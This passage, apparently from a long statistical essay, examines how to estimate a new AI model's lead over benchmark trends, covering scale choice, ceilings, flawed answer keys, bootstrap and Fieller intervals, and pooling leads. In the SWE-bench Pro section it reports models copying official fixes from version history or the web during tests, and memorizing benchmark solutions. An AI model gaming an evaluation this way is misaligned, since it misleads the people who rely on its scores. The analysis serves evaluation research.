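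Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the ECI, by contrast, describes the scale as linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It treats a change in the slope as a sign of faster or slower progress, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

Lewis's argument is stronger for general capability. The ECI's formula defines its steps as equal, and there is no independent measure of capability to check them against. But Lewis also conceded that some scales are clearly worse than others, since capability must be closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250. The logit is a reasonable choice among several, and a straight line in logits is a modelling assumption that can be wrong.

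### Whether months avoid the problem

A months-ahead estimate seems to avoid the objection because it measures time. Estimating when the trend will reach 78% seems to require only a steady relationship between scores and dates, not knowledge of how much capability separates 63% from 78%.

Shifting or stretching the logit scale doesn't change a model's lead in months, because it changes the gap and the slope by the same factor. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, comes with a capability index that counts ten points per logit and sets Kimi K2.7 at zero. A lead in months calculated from these points would be the same as one calculated from logits.

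A nonlinear change of scale is different. The table below shows straight-line fits to the same six records on five scales. The last scale, the logarithm of the share of tasks failed, is one of those AI Impacts tried on AlexNet.

| Scale | Largest miss on a record | Line reaches 50% | Line reaches 78% | Lead in month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.8 points | month 11.0 | month 21.1 | 3.1 months |
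| Probit | 2.1 points | month 11.0 | month 21.0 | 3.0 months |
| Raw percentage | 2.9 points | month 11.0 | month 20.8 | 2.8 months |
| Logarithm of the score | 3.2 points | month 11.4 | month 17.3 | −0.7 months |
| Logarithm of the share failed | 4.6 points | month 10.4 | month 26.8 | 8.8 months |

All five lines reach 50% within a month of one another, because records above and below 50% constrain them. The dates when they reach 78% are more than nine months apart, because the highest earlier record is 63% and beyond that only the shape of the scale determines where each line goes.

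A new record is higher than all earlier ones, so measuring its lead almost always means extending the trend line beyond the data. An analyst using just the order of the scores could conclude only that a steadily rising trend reaches 78% some time after month 15, when the record was 63%, so the lead could be anything greater than −3 months. Any more precise estimate depends on an assumption about the scale.

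Two of the scales are easy to reject. The line through the logarithms of the scores passes 100% before month 21. On the scale of tasks failed, the records lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, which suggests that a straight line is the wrong shape. The other three scales give estimates within a third of a month of each other, although the raw percentage line would also eventually pass 100%. So for a score of 78%, the choice between the logit and the other two affects the estimate much less than a disputed release date does.

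The three scales no longer agree near the top of the benchmark. If the new model had scored 95%, it would be 8.8 months ahead on raw percentages, 14.4 months ahead on probits and 16.5 months ahead on logits. For scores this high, an analyst should calculate the lead on at least two scales and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty, because a bootstrap that refits the same kind of line each time doesn't measure it.

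The scale also affects comparisons between leads. If two models released a year apart were each three months ahead, their leaps were equally large only if a month of progress meant the same amount of improvement in both years. Even if scores have risen steadily with release date in the past, they may not continue to do so, and only backtests and later releases can check this.

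## Scores near the limits, flawed questions and memorized answers

Small differences in score near 0% or 100% turn into large differences in months. Flawed questions make this worse by bringing the real upper limit closer to the models' scores.

### Close to 0% and 100%

On the invented benchmark with a new record every three months, going from 50% to 51% takes about ten days, from 95% to 96% almost two months, and from 98% to 99% more than five months. If the benchmark has 100 questions, each of these steps is one question, so near 100% one lucky guess or one error in the answer key can add months to a model's lead.

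A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no logit, because the formula then requires the logarithm of zero or a division by zero. Every older model completed zero attacks on The Last Ones, so the number of completed attacks gives no trend. Statisticians sometimes avoid this problem by adding half a success and half a failure to each count, which turns 0 out of 10 into 4.5%. But all the older models with ten attempts would then have the same score, so the trend line would be flat and its slope, which we need to divide by, would be zero.

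The same thing happens at the top of the scale. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 100% on SCONE-bench, Anthropic's collection of 405 cryptocurrency contracts that thieves had exploited. We can't tell from a perfect score whether the model was barely good enough for the hardest contract or far better than it needed to be.

### Correcting for guessing and broken questions

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. On a test where a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, a model that knows everything scores about 90%. These limits are the guessing floor g and the ceiling c. If a model has truly mastered a share q of the material, its expected score is

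p = c·q + g·(1 − q).

Solving for q gives the corrected score, usually written p':

p' = (p − g) / (c − g).

The analyst then takes the logit of p' instead of p. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, a score of 40% becomes 20%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the same formula for human graders who reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. Epoch AI applied the formula to WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and set any score below the guessing rate to zero.

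Suppose the invented benchmark has a ceiling of 90%. Dividing every score by 0.9 raises the last record from 63% to 70% and the new model's score from 78% to 86.7%. Refitting the line raises the slope from 0.1255 to 0.137 logits a month, but the gap between the new model and the line grows much more, from 0.386 to 0.673 logits. The same raw scores therefore give a lead of 0.673 / 0.137 ≈ 4.9 months instead of 3.1.

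| Ceiling | New model's corrected score | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 3.1 months |
| 95% | 82.1% | 3.8 months |
| 90% | 86.7% | 4.9 months |
| 85% | 91.8% | 7.0 months |
| 80% | 97.5% | 12.9 months |

The estimated lead grows sharply as the assumed ceiling gets closer to the new model's score. An analyst who isn't sure whether the ceiling is 90% or 80% can't say whether the model is five months ahead or thirteen.

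Correcting for a guessing floor of 10%, with no ceiling below 100%, has the opposite effect here. It lowers the early, low records the most, which makes the line steeper and reduces the lead to 1.7 months. Correcting for both a 10% floor and a 90% ceiling gives 3.3 months, close to the original 3.1, but only because the two errors happen to cancel.

### The plateau on SWE-bench Verified

Point Estimate calculated Mythos Preview's ten-month lead from scores on SWE-bench Verified, with no correction for the benchmark's maximum score. Each of the benchmark's 500 problems is based on a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the old code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

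Between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4% of them:

- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
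- 18.8% had tests that were too wide. In another example, the tests cover three separate bugs and the description covers one.
- 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified to remove such problems, with three experts checking every candidate. The audit deliberately looked at hard cases, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it does mean that about 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are flawed, which implies a ceiling of 83.6% or lower.

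In April, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, failing about 30 problems on average. Even if all of those were flawed, it must have passed more than 50 other flawed problems.

A plateau inflates a lead because it flattens the fitted line, so each logit counts for more months. It also lowers the line at the release date, which makes the gap larger. On the invented benchmark, suppose the records after month 15 rise only to 64%, 65% and 66% in months 18, 21 and 24, and a new model then scores 88% in month 27. That score is almost exactly on the trend from before the plateau, but a line fitted to all nine records has a slope of only 0.09 logits per month and puts the model 8.1 months ahead.

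The effect on SWE-bench Verified could have been even larger. At the pace of the six months before the audit, scores would have taken about 22 months to rise from 80.9% to 93.9%.

The plateau probably came from the benchmark and not from a stall in coding ability, since Point Estimate noted that models were rapidly becoming more useful for real programming during the same period. The long lead measured after the plateau is therefore probably not a fair estimate. Correcting for the ceiling doesn't fix it, because with c = 83.6%, the old record of 80.9% becomes 96.8% and Mythos Preview's score becomes 112%, which has no logit. It is best to leave this benchmark out.

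OpenAI had called the flawed problems "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can beat the ceiling by remembering the original fixes to ones that are only extremely difficult. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the software's developers had added it around version 4.1.

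OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one of the original files word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem description and its fix from little more than an ID number. All three models had evidently been trained on at least some of the problems, so memorization may also have raised the earlier records. To reach 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have memorized more of the solutions or guessed unstated requirements better, and neither of these is what the benchmark was meant to measure.

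### SWE-bench Pro and the dispute over memorization

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks. Its creators took the tasks from projects whose licences require anyone who reuses the code to share their own, because such code is less likely to be in training data. Mythos Preview scored 77.8%, against 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Opus 4.6. Point Estimate put Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend, its largest lead on any benchmark the writer considered high-quality.

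A 20-point gain amounts to so few months because scores on this benchmark were rising fast. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, reports that they rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At that rate, about 0.32 logits a month, the climb from 57.7% to 77.8% takes just under three months.

Anthropic acknowledged signs of memorization in all the SWE-bench versions it checked. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then appeared to recall the official one. To find out how much memorization affected the scores, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each solution with the official fix and estimate the probability that it was memorized. This auditing model looked for signs such as distinctive comments copied word for word, and was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed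 every problem on which any attempt by any compared model looked suspicious, and recalculated all the scores.

With a cutoff at a probability of 0.7, this removed 8–15% of each benchmark and reduced Mythos Preview's margin over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The margin remained large at every other cutoff that left enough problems to measure it. Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the gains. It added that the model also improved on internal benchmarks that aren't in any training data, though outsiders can't check those benchmarks.

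Lowering Mythos Preview's SWE-bench Pro score by 3.5 points would shrink its lead by about 0.6 months at the recent pace. So if the auditor is reliable, most of the three-month lead remains.

K. Matthew Dupree, writing as kmdupr33, objected that an unreliable auditor could clear a model whose gains came entirely from memory. Dupree's *anthropic-error* simulates 500 problems. An older model solves about 80% of them. A newer one solves the same problems plus half of the rest, which it has memorized, for a total of about 90%. A simulated auditor gives every problem a random suspicion score, then adds a random amount to the scores of the memorized ones. Removing all problems with a score above 0.7 reduces the newer model's lead only from ten points to about 9.4.

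However, Dupree's program filters each model by its own suspicion scores, so it can remove the newer model's memorized solutions while keeping the older model's failures on the same problems. Anthropic removed a suspicious problem for all models. Applying that rule to Dupree's simulated data reduces the margin from 10 points to about 4.5, so Anthropic's method would have caught much of this particular fraud.

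Dupree's broader point that the result depends on the auditor's accuracy still holds, and Anthropic itself called the auditor imperfect. If the auditor's scores were pure noise, the filter would remove problems at random, and the margin would remain however much the model had memorized.

Point Estimate found a reason to doubt Anthropic's memorization analysis. Reading values off Anthropic's chart, it got a median memorization probability of 42% on SWE-bench Pro and 35% on SWE-bench Verified. One would expect the reverse, since OpenAI had found far less contamination in SWE-bench Pro. Either Mythos Preview had seen many of the SWE-bench Pro solutions, or the probabilities are a poor measure of memorization. The same chart also implies a SWE-bench Pro score of 84.8%, while Anthropic's results table gives 77.8%. The difference equals about 1.4 months of progress at the recent pace. Point Estimate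 used the lower figure because Anthropic had repeated it in many documents.

Other tests check for memorization more directly. Point Estimate suggested asking the model to explain a solution from the problem description, without access to the code, or to complete a description from its first sentence. Another option is to change the questions. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, in the training data, so it rewrote 100 items to change the correct answer while keeping the difficulty about the same. Mythos Preview scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, which is good evidence that it wasn't relying on memorized answers on CharXiv.

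A model can also look up an answer during the test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes how models could find the official fix in a project's version history or download it from the internet. CAIS hid the history and blocked the relevant websites, but warned that stronger models might find other ways around the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the version history.

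OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the later audit. An automated review with a final human check marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate review by software engineers marked 34.1%. Some of the flaws make tasks easier, so the ceiling on scores is higher than the roughly 70% left after subtracting every broken task. A test that checks only part of the requested feature, for instance, lets an incomplete solution pass. The engineers labeled 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks with this flaw. Subtracting those from their total leaves roughly 25% of tasks that are unfairly hard and a ceiling of about 75%, slightly below Mythos Preview's score.

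The three-month lead could therefore be too short or too long. Correcting for a ceiling would probably lengthen it, and removing memorized or copied solutions would shorten it.

### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem with its answer key. Point Estimate mentioned a report by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature. According to the report, about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of this element, and it may be neither noble nor a gas.

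In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimate expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public questions and about 18% for a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to dispute a question, which explains part of the difference from FutureHouse's estimate. The way they collected the questions probably made errors more common. They rejected any question that existing AI models answered correctly, but a question with a wrong answer key could pass this filter because a model that gave the right answer was marked wrong.

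*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions, confirming 668 without changes, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many corrections were to the formatting or the explanation of the answer, so the highest achievable score can't be calculated directly from these counts. Eight leading models scored 7–10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30–40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

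The errors have only a modest effect on Mythos Preview's lead of 1.2 months. If all the answers in dispute were wrong, the ceiling would be about 85%, and Mythos Preview's gain over the previous record would grow from 0.42 to 0.52 logits. The trend would also become steeper, which would cancel part of the increase. The same ceiling more than doubled the lead on the invented benchmark because the new model had scored 78% there, close to the ceiling.

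### Ceilings on the cyber benchmarks

Saturation can hide a lead as well as inflate one. Anthropic reported that when it announced Mythos Preview, no public benchmark for writing exploits was hard enough to measure the model's abilities. Two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out within about a month. Epoch AI included both in its index of cyber skills and set ceilings for two of the index's benchmarks. These choices affect its much higher estimate of the model's cyber lead.

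CyberGym gives a model descriptions of 1,507 known software vulnerabilities, and for each one the model has to write an input that crashes the program. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, and set the ceiling at 95%. It suspected that the real ceiling was lower, because the instructions don't make clear that a crash counts only if it comes from the described flaw. Frontier models can crash over 95% of the programs if any flaw counts. Epoch AI therefore considered the benchmark essentially saturated, while Point Estimate had treated it as unsaturated and as the strongest evidence against a large jump.

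The disagreement matters because the gap in logits between Mythos Preview (83.1%) and GPT-5.5 (81.8%) depends on the ceiling. The gap is 0.09 with a ceiling of 100% and 0.12 with a ceiling of 95%, but it would be 0.54 if the real ceiling were 85%. A near tie on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally capable unless the ceiling is well above both scores.

ExploitGym tests whether a model can use a real vulnerability to run its own code on the target. Some of the benchmark's 898 vulnerabilities don't allow this. Its creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% probably do, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65%, or about 584 vulnerabilities. Epoch AI also found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

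A ceiling matters little when scores are far below it. If p is much smaller than c, the logit of p/c is close to ln(p) − ln(c), so lowering the ceiling raises every model's logit by nearly the same amount and hardly changes the distances between models. For example, scores of 5% and 10% are 0.75 logits apart with a ceiling of 100% and 0.81 apart with a ceiling of 50%. New, difficult benchmarks have this advantage over old ones, but they have fewer past records from which to estimate a trend.

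## Bootstrap bands and the uncertainty they leave out

A bootstrap estimates how much a model's lead might have changed if the earlier record scores had been slightly different. Its accuracy depends on the resampling method and the number of records.

### Two ways to resample

The simplest version resamples the records themselves. On the invented benchmark with a new record every three months, it works like this:

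1. Pick six records at random from the original six, putting each one back after the pick so that it can come up again.
2. Fit a logit-linear trend to the six picks. A record that came up twice counts twice.
3. Calculate the new model's lead over this line.
4. Repeat the whole procedure thousands of times and sort the leads. The middle 90% of them make a 90% interval.

The line fitted to the original six records puts the new model 3.1 months ahead. One draw might consist of the records from months 0, 0, 6, 9, 15 and 15, and the line fitted to those puts the model 2.7 months ahead. Another might consist of the records from months 3, 6, 6, 9, 12 and 12, which put it 3.8 months ahead. The same draws produce the shaded band on a chart, which covers the middle 90% of the lines' heights at each date.

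The other version resamples residuals, the vertical distances between the records and the line. On the invented benchmark they are −0.007, 0.058, −0.082, 0.049, −0.047 and 0.029 logits. The program keeps all six dates and gives each a new score, the height of the line plus a residual picked at random. In month 15 the line's height is 0.503, so if the program picks the residual from month 6, the new logit is 0.421 and the record becomes 60% instead of 63%. In one draw, the six dates get the residuals from months 9, 6, 15, 3, 12 and 6, and the lead comes out at 3.7 months.

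Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that resampling whole observations can give very poor results when a fit depends on a few of them. With six records, about a third of draws leave out the latest one, and some draws contain only records from a short period, which makes the slope unreliable. Resampling residuals avoids this because every draw covers the full range of dates. But it assumes that the trend is a straight line and that the scatter around it is about the same at all dates. It can also produce a "record" that is lower than the one before.

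Point Estimate shades 50% and 90% trend bands on its charts and describes them as reflecting uncertainty in the line given the small set of records. It does not say which version of the bootstrap it used or how many resamples it drew. The number of resamples is probably the less important omission. Hesterberg recommends 1,000 for rough work and 10,000 or more for accuracy, but drawing more only reduces the random variation from resampling. It doesn't add records, and six records allow only 462 different resamples if order doesn't matter.

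Both versions also treat the list of records as fixed. Resampling all the models on the benchmark and picking out the records again each time is a poor way to account for the luck in that list, because a record is a maximum, and according to Hesterberg the bootstrap fails altogether for a maximum. The top score in a resampled dataset can never be higher than the original top score, and with many models it is the same in about 63% of draws.

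### Three records

The bootstrap can fail completely on a very short series. Suppose the invented benchmark had only its last three records, from months 9, 12 and 15. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three records from three with replacement, and they produce only five outcomes.

| Records in the draw | Chance | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 in 27 | 3.2 months |
| Only months 9 and 12 | 6 in 27 | 6.7 months |
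| Only months 9 and 15 | 6 in 27 | 3.0 months |
| Only months 12 and 15 | 6 in 27 | 1.9 months |
| One record, three times | 3 in 27 | none |

One draw in nine repeats a single record, which can't determine a slope, so the program has to discard the draw or stop with an error. Two thirds of the draws contain only two different records, and the fitted line passes exactly through both, as if they had no error. The 90% interval from the valid draws runs from 1.9 to 6.7 months, which are the lowest and highest of the only four estimates those draws can produce.

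Draws without a slope quickly become rare as records are added, falling from 1 in 64 with four records to 1 in 7,776 with six. Bootstrap intervals from small samples still tend to be too narrow, because a fitted line runs closer to its own records than the true trend does, which makes the residuals too small on average. According to Hesterberg, residual resampling shrinks the spread of the draws by a factor of √((n − p)/n), where n is the number of observations and p is the number of quantities the fit estimates. A straight line has two, the slope and the intercept, so with six records the factor is 0.82.

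Taking the middle 90% of the draws narrows the interval further, because it ignores the uncertainty in the estimate of the scatter. In Hesterberg's calculation for the average of five observations, the two effects together make a 95% interval miss the true value about 15% of the time instead of 5%. Hesterberg says the bootstrap is better suited to large samples and classical formulas to small ones, the reverse of what many people think.

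### Dividing by an uncertain slope

A lead in months is a score gap divided by the trend's slope, so its uncertainty is lopsided. Suppose the estimated slope gives a lead of 12 months. If the true slope is half as steep, the lead is 24 months, which is 12 months longer. If the true slope is one and a half times as steep, the lead is eight months, which is only four months shorter.

A forecast by Pimpale and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They used the scores of only eight models to estimate when AI agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning. Their best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, based on 10,000 bootstrap draws. The interval extended 16 months before the best guess and 77 months after it. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, also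 had longer tails on the late side.

The date on which the line reaches the new model's score, (y − a)/b, is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that if the denominator follows a bell curve, such a ratio has no mean or variance, because denominators close to zero produce ratios of any size. The mean of the leads from the bootstrap draws is therefore unreliable, since one almost flat line can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. The median does not have this problem.

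The classic solution is Fieller's method, which the statistician E. C. Fieller published in 1940. It avoids the division by testing every possible date T separately. If the line's height on that date is close enough to the new model's score, given the uncertainty in the line, T stays in the interval. For a straight-line trend the condition is

|y − (a + bT)| ≤ q·s·√(1/n + (T − t̄)²/S).

In this formula, y is the new model's logit, n is the number of records and t̄ is their average month. S is the sum of the squared distances of the record dates from t̄, which is 157.5 on the invented benchmark. The typical distance of a record from the line is s = √(sum of squared residuals / (n − 2)), which is 0.062 logits on the same benchmark. The multiplier q comes from Student's t-distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal curve to allow for s being an estimate. For a 90% interval, q is 2.13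 with six records and 6.31 with three.

The right-hand side grows as T moves away from the records, so the method allows larger misses on distant dates. This puts the late end of the interval further from the estimate than the early end. With all six records, the line could reach the new model's score between month 19.9 and month 22.4. The model came out in month 18, so its estimated lead is 3.1 months, with an interval from 1.9 to 4.4.

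With only the last three records, the estimate is almost the same, at 3.2 months, but Fieller's 90% interval runs from −1.3 to 57 months. The bootstrap interval of 1.9 to 6.7 months greatly understates the uncertainty of an estimate based on three records.

At 95% confidence, the interval for three records has no upper limit because the slope is not clearly different from zero. The line might be nearly flat and take any length of time to reach the new score, or it might slope downwards and have passed that score long ago. The interval excludes only leads between about −18 and −3 months. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) acknowledges that people often find such results counter-intuitive, but they correctly describe which values are consistent with the data.

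Franz cites a theorem that any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio, as the ordinary bootstrap does, can fall short of its stated confidence level by any amount. A special version of the bootstrap avoids this problem by resampling the gap between the line and the score, measured in standard errors, instead of the ratio. Franz also warns against reporting only the ratios with finite intervals, because the stated confidence level then no longer holds. An analyst who drops every benchmark with a nearly flat trend without saying so makes this mistake. It is better to list those benchmarks and state that their records can't bound the lead.

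### The trend band and the prediction interval

A trend band shows where the trend line probably lies. Even if we knew the line exactly, new models would scatter around it, as earlier models did. A prediction interval includes this scatter, so it shows where the next record-setting model will probably score.

The textbook formulas differ by a single term. The trend band extends above and below the line by

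q·s·√(1/n + (T − t̄)²/S),

and the prediction interval by

q·s·√(1 + 1/n + (T − t̄)²/S).

The extra 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter. In month 18 of the invented benchmark, the 90% trend band extends 0.124 logits to either side, and the prediction interval extends 0.182. Dividing by the fitted slope of 0.1255 logits per month gives about 1.0 and 1.45 months. In percentages, the trend band runs from 68% to 73% and the prediction interval from 67% to 74%. A band based on resampled residuals, which is narrower for the two reasons described above, would extend only about 0.6 months to either side.

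An analyst needs the prediction interval to tell whether a model is unusual. Suppose a model in month 18 is 1.2 months ahead. It is outside the trend band, so it is probably ahead of the true trend. But it is inside the prediction interval, which means that earlier records have strayed about as far from the line. The original new model, which scored 78% and is 3.1 months ahead, is outside both, so it does count as unusual, although the invented records follow their line more closely than most real ones would.

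The distinction matters more as records accumulate. With thousands of records, the trend band would shrink almost to a line, and nearly every new model would fall outside it. But the prediction interval would never become narrower than about 0.8 months on either side.

The bands on Point Estimate's charts are trend bands, so a point outside one of them isn't evidence of a jump by itself. A single point outside a 90% prediction interval isn't very strong evidence either, because about one new record in ten will land there by chance, and people are most likely to check models whose high scores have already attracted attention.

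### Epoch AI's prediction interval

In its September 2026 analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI published a prediction interval for the next record. It starts from 500 bootstrap versions of the index, each with slightly different scores for the models. Epoch AI fits a trend line to the records in every version, then adds the scatter around that line. The probability that the next record, at date t, has a score of x or less is

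F(x | t) = (1/D) · Σ F_ν((x − a_d − b_d·t) / s_d).

D is the number of versions, which is 500. For version d, a_d and b_d are the intercept and slope of the line, and s_d is the typical distance of the records from it. F_ν is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t-distribution, which has thicker tails when there are fewer records. Each version gives a probability, and the formula averages all 500. The 90% interval runs from the score where this average is 5% to the score where it is 95%.

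For 9 June 2026, the trend is 161.95 points and the interval runs from 158.91 to 166.90. The trend rises about 1.18 points a month, so a record-setting model released that day could be anywhere from 2.6 months behind the trend to 4.2 months ahead without being unusual. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.48, which put it about two weeks ahead of the trend.

The same kind of interval covers far more time when the trend is slower. Before reasoning models, the ECI was rising by about half a point a month. Epoch AI's interval for 27 February 2025, at the end of that earlier trend, runs from almost ten months behind to nine months ahead. GPT-4.5, released that day, was almost four months ahead, which is well inside this interval but would be near the edge of the 2026 one.

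Given these widths, the published leads of one or two months are well within the ordinary scatter of record-setting models, at least on the ECI.

The formula may make the interval slightly too narrow because it treats each version's line as exact. The textbook formula also allows for error from fitting the line to only 13 records, which would widen the scatter on 9 June by about 12%. The 500 lines vary because the models' scores are uncertain, not because there are few records, so their variation doesn't fully replace this allowance. Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model in November 2026 (*Our latest work*), so the September intervals come from the older method.

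### What a trend band leaves out

Point Estimate says its bands "do not include all sources of uncertainty". The uncertainty from several of the missing sources is as large as the estimated leads.

One is sampling error in the new model's score. A benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained, and with a different selection the model would have scored a little higher or lower. In logits, the standard error from this is

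1/√(N·p(1 − p)),

where N is the number of tasks and p is the score. Mythos Preview's 77.8% on the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro has a standard error of about 0.09 logits, or 1.5 percentage points. At the invented benchmark's slope this is 0.7 months. SWE-bench Pro scores were rising much faster, at about 0.32 logits a month, so there it is only 0.3 months. A 90% range is about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and the invented slope, the standard error alone would be 1.9 months.

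The formula somewhat overstates the error. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection raises the old records as well as the new score, and part of the error cancels. A prediction interval also includes some of the sampling error already, because that error adds to the old scores' scatter around the line. Adding the full standard error to the interval would count that part twice.

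Errors that several records share are harder to deal with, because a bootstrap treats the records as independent. Neighbouring records may come from the same company or depend on the same scaffold. Suppose a better scaffold added 0.1 logits, about 2.5 percentage points, to each of the last three records on the invented benchmark, and the new model was tested without it. Removing this advantage from the old scores would raise the new model's lead from 3.1 to 4.5 months. Resampling can't reveal the error, because the scaffold raised all three scores by the same amount.

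The ECI probably has shared errors as well. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and the uncertainty grows with distance from these two. The 90% range for GPT-5.1, which is close to GPT-5, is about 1.1 points to either side. For Fable 5 it is over three points, or about 2.7 months. If the scale stretches too much above 150, all the newest models will score too high. Epoch AI's 500 versions preserve these shared errors better than resampling the records would, because each version recalculates all the scores.

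A trend band also leaves out uncertainty in the release dates. Mythos Preview's date is uncertain by two months, which is more than the half-width of either 90% interval on the invented benchmark.

The largest uncertainty that bootstrap bands leave out may be the shape of the trend, because every draw fits a straight line. On the invented benchmark with a plateau, Fieller's 90% interval for the new model's 8.1-month lead runs from 3.9 to 14.4 months. If the plateau came from flawed questions and the earlier pace was the real one, the true lead is about zero, which is almost four months below even this wide interval.

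### When deviations accumulate

All the intervals so far assume that each record's distance from the line has nothing to do with the next one's. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argued that technology doesn't behave this way. They compared two models of progress. In both, y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, and μ is its average change per year. The usual trend line is

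y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t,

where e_t is a random deviation that affects only year t. Their alternative is a random walk with drift,

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

In a random walk, each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so every random change n_t shifts the series permanently. If an invention makes solar panels unexpectedly cheap this year, the trend line predicts a return to the old path, while the random walk predicts normal progress from the new, lower price.

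For a random walk, the best forecast starts from the latest data point and adds the average past step for each period ahead. Its expected squared error is

K²·(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of the random changes, τ is the number of periods ahead and m is the number of past steps used to estimate the average. The first term comes from new random changes that pile up, and would remain even with unlimited past data. The second comes from error in the estimated pace.

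On the invented benchmark, a period is three months, and the five past steps average 0.384 logits. The forecast for month 18 is 0.532 + 0.384 = 0.916 logits, or 71%, which puts the new model 2.7 months ahead instead of 3.1. The prediction interval widens, and the difference in width grows with the time since the last record.

| Time since the last record | 90% half-width, straight line | 90% half-width, random walk |
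|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.45 months | 2.2 months |
| 12 months | 2.0 months | 5.3 months |

Even by this standard, the new model in month 18 is unusual, but only just.

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to Japanese beer. They made forecasts from past dates, using only the five most recent yearly changes, and compared them with what happened. In over 6,000 forecasts, errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because good years tend to follow good years, and adding this pattern to the model made the match much better. The random walk was also more accurate on average than a fitted line, especially over short periods.

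A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), tested cost forecasts based on Wright's law, which relates cost to total past production instead of time. These were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time, and when one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

These results are about yearly costs, so they don't prove that benchmark scores follow a random walk. The invented scores don't look like a random walk. Their steps are 0.44, 0.24, 0.51, 0.28 and 0.45 logits, and alternating large and small steps are typical of independent scatter around a fixed line, because a record that is too high by luck makes the next step look small. But five steps are too few to tell which pattern the scores follow, and a real benchmark rarely has many more.

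AI progress probably combines temporary and lasting deviations from the trend. A lucky run on a test doesn't help the next model, but a better training method can be reused in later models and copied by rivals, so its effect lasts. To the extent that progress comes from lasting improvements, intervals around a straight line are too narrow, and a new model's lead is better measured from the last record, as AI Impacts did for its historical cases.

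## Combining benchmarks: a median of leads or a single index

An analyst can estimate a single lead for a model in two main ways. One is to calculate its lead on every benchmark and combine the results, usually by taking the median. The other is to merge the scores into a single capability index and measure the lead against the trend in that index. For Mythos Preview's cyber skills, one median gave a lead of under one month and one index gave about seven months.

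### Pooling by median

Suppose an analyst has three benchmarks, X, Y and Z. Each draw of the bootstrap gives three leads for the new model, and the analyst keeps the middle one. Three draws might look like this, with all leads in months:

| Draw | X | Y | Z | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.1 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

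The three medians are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 in order, so the headline lead is 0.9 months. A real analysis has thousands of draws, and its range comes from percentiles of the sorted medians. The 90th percentile, for example, is the value that 90% of the medians don't exceed.

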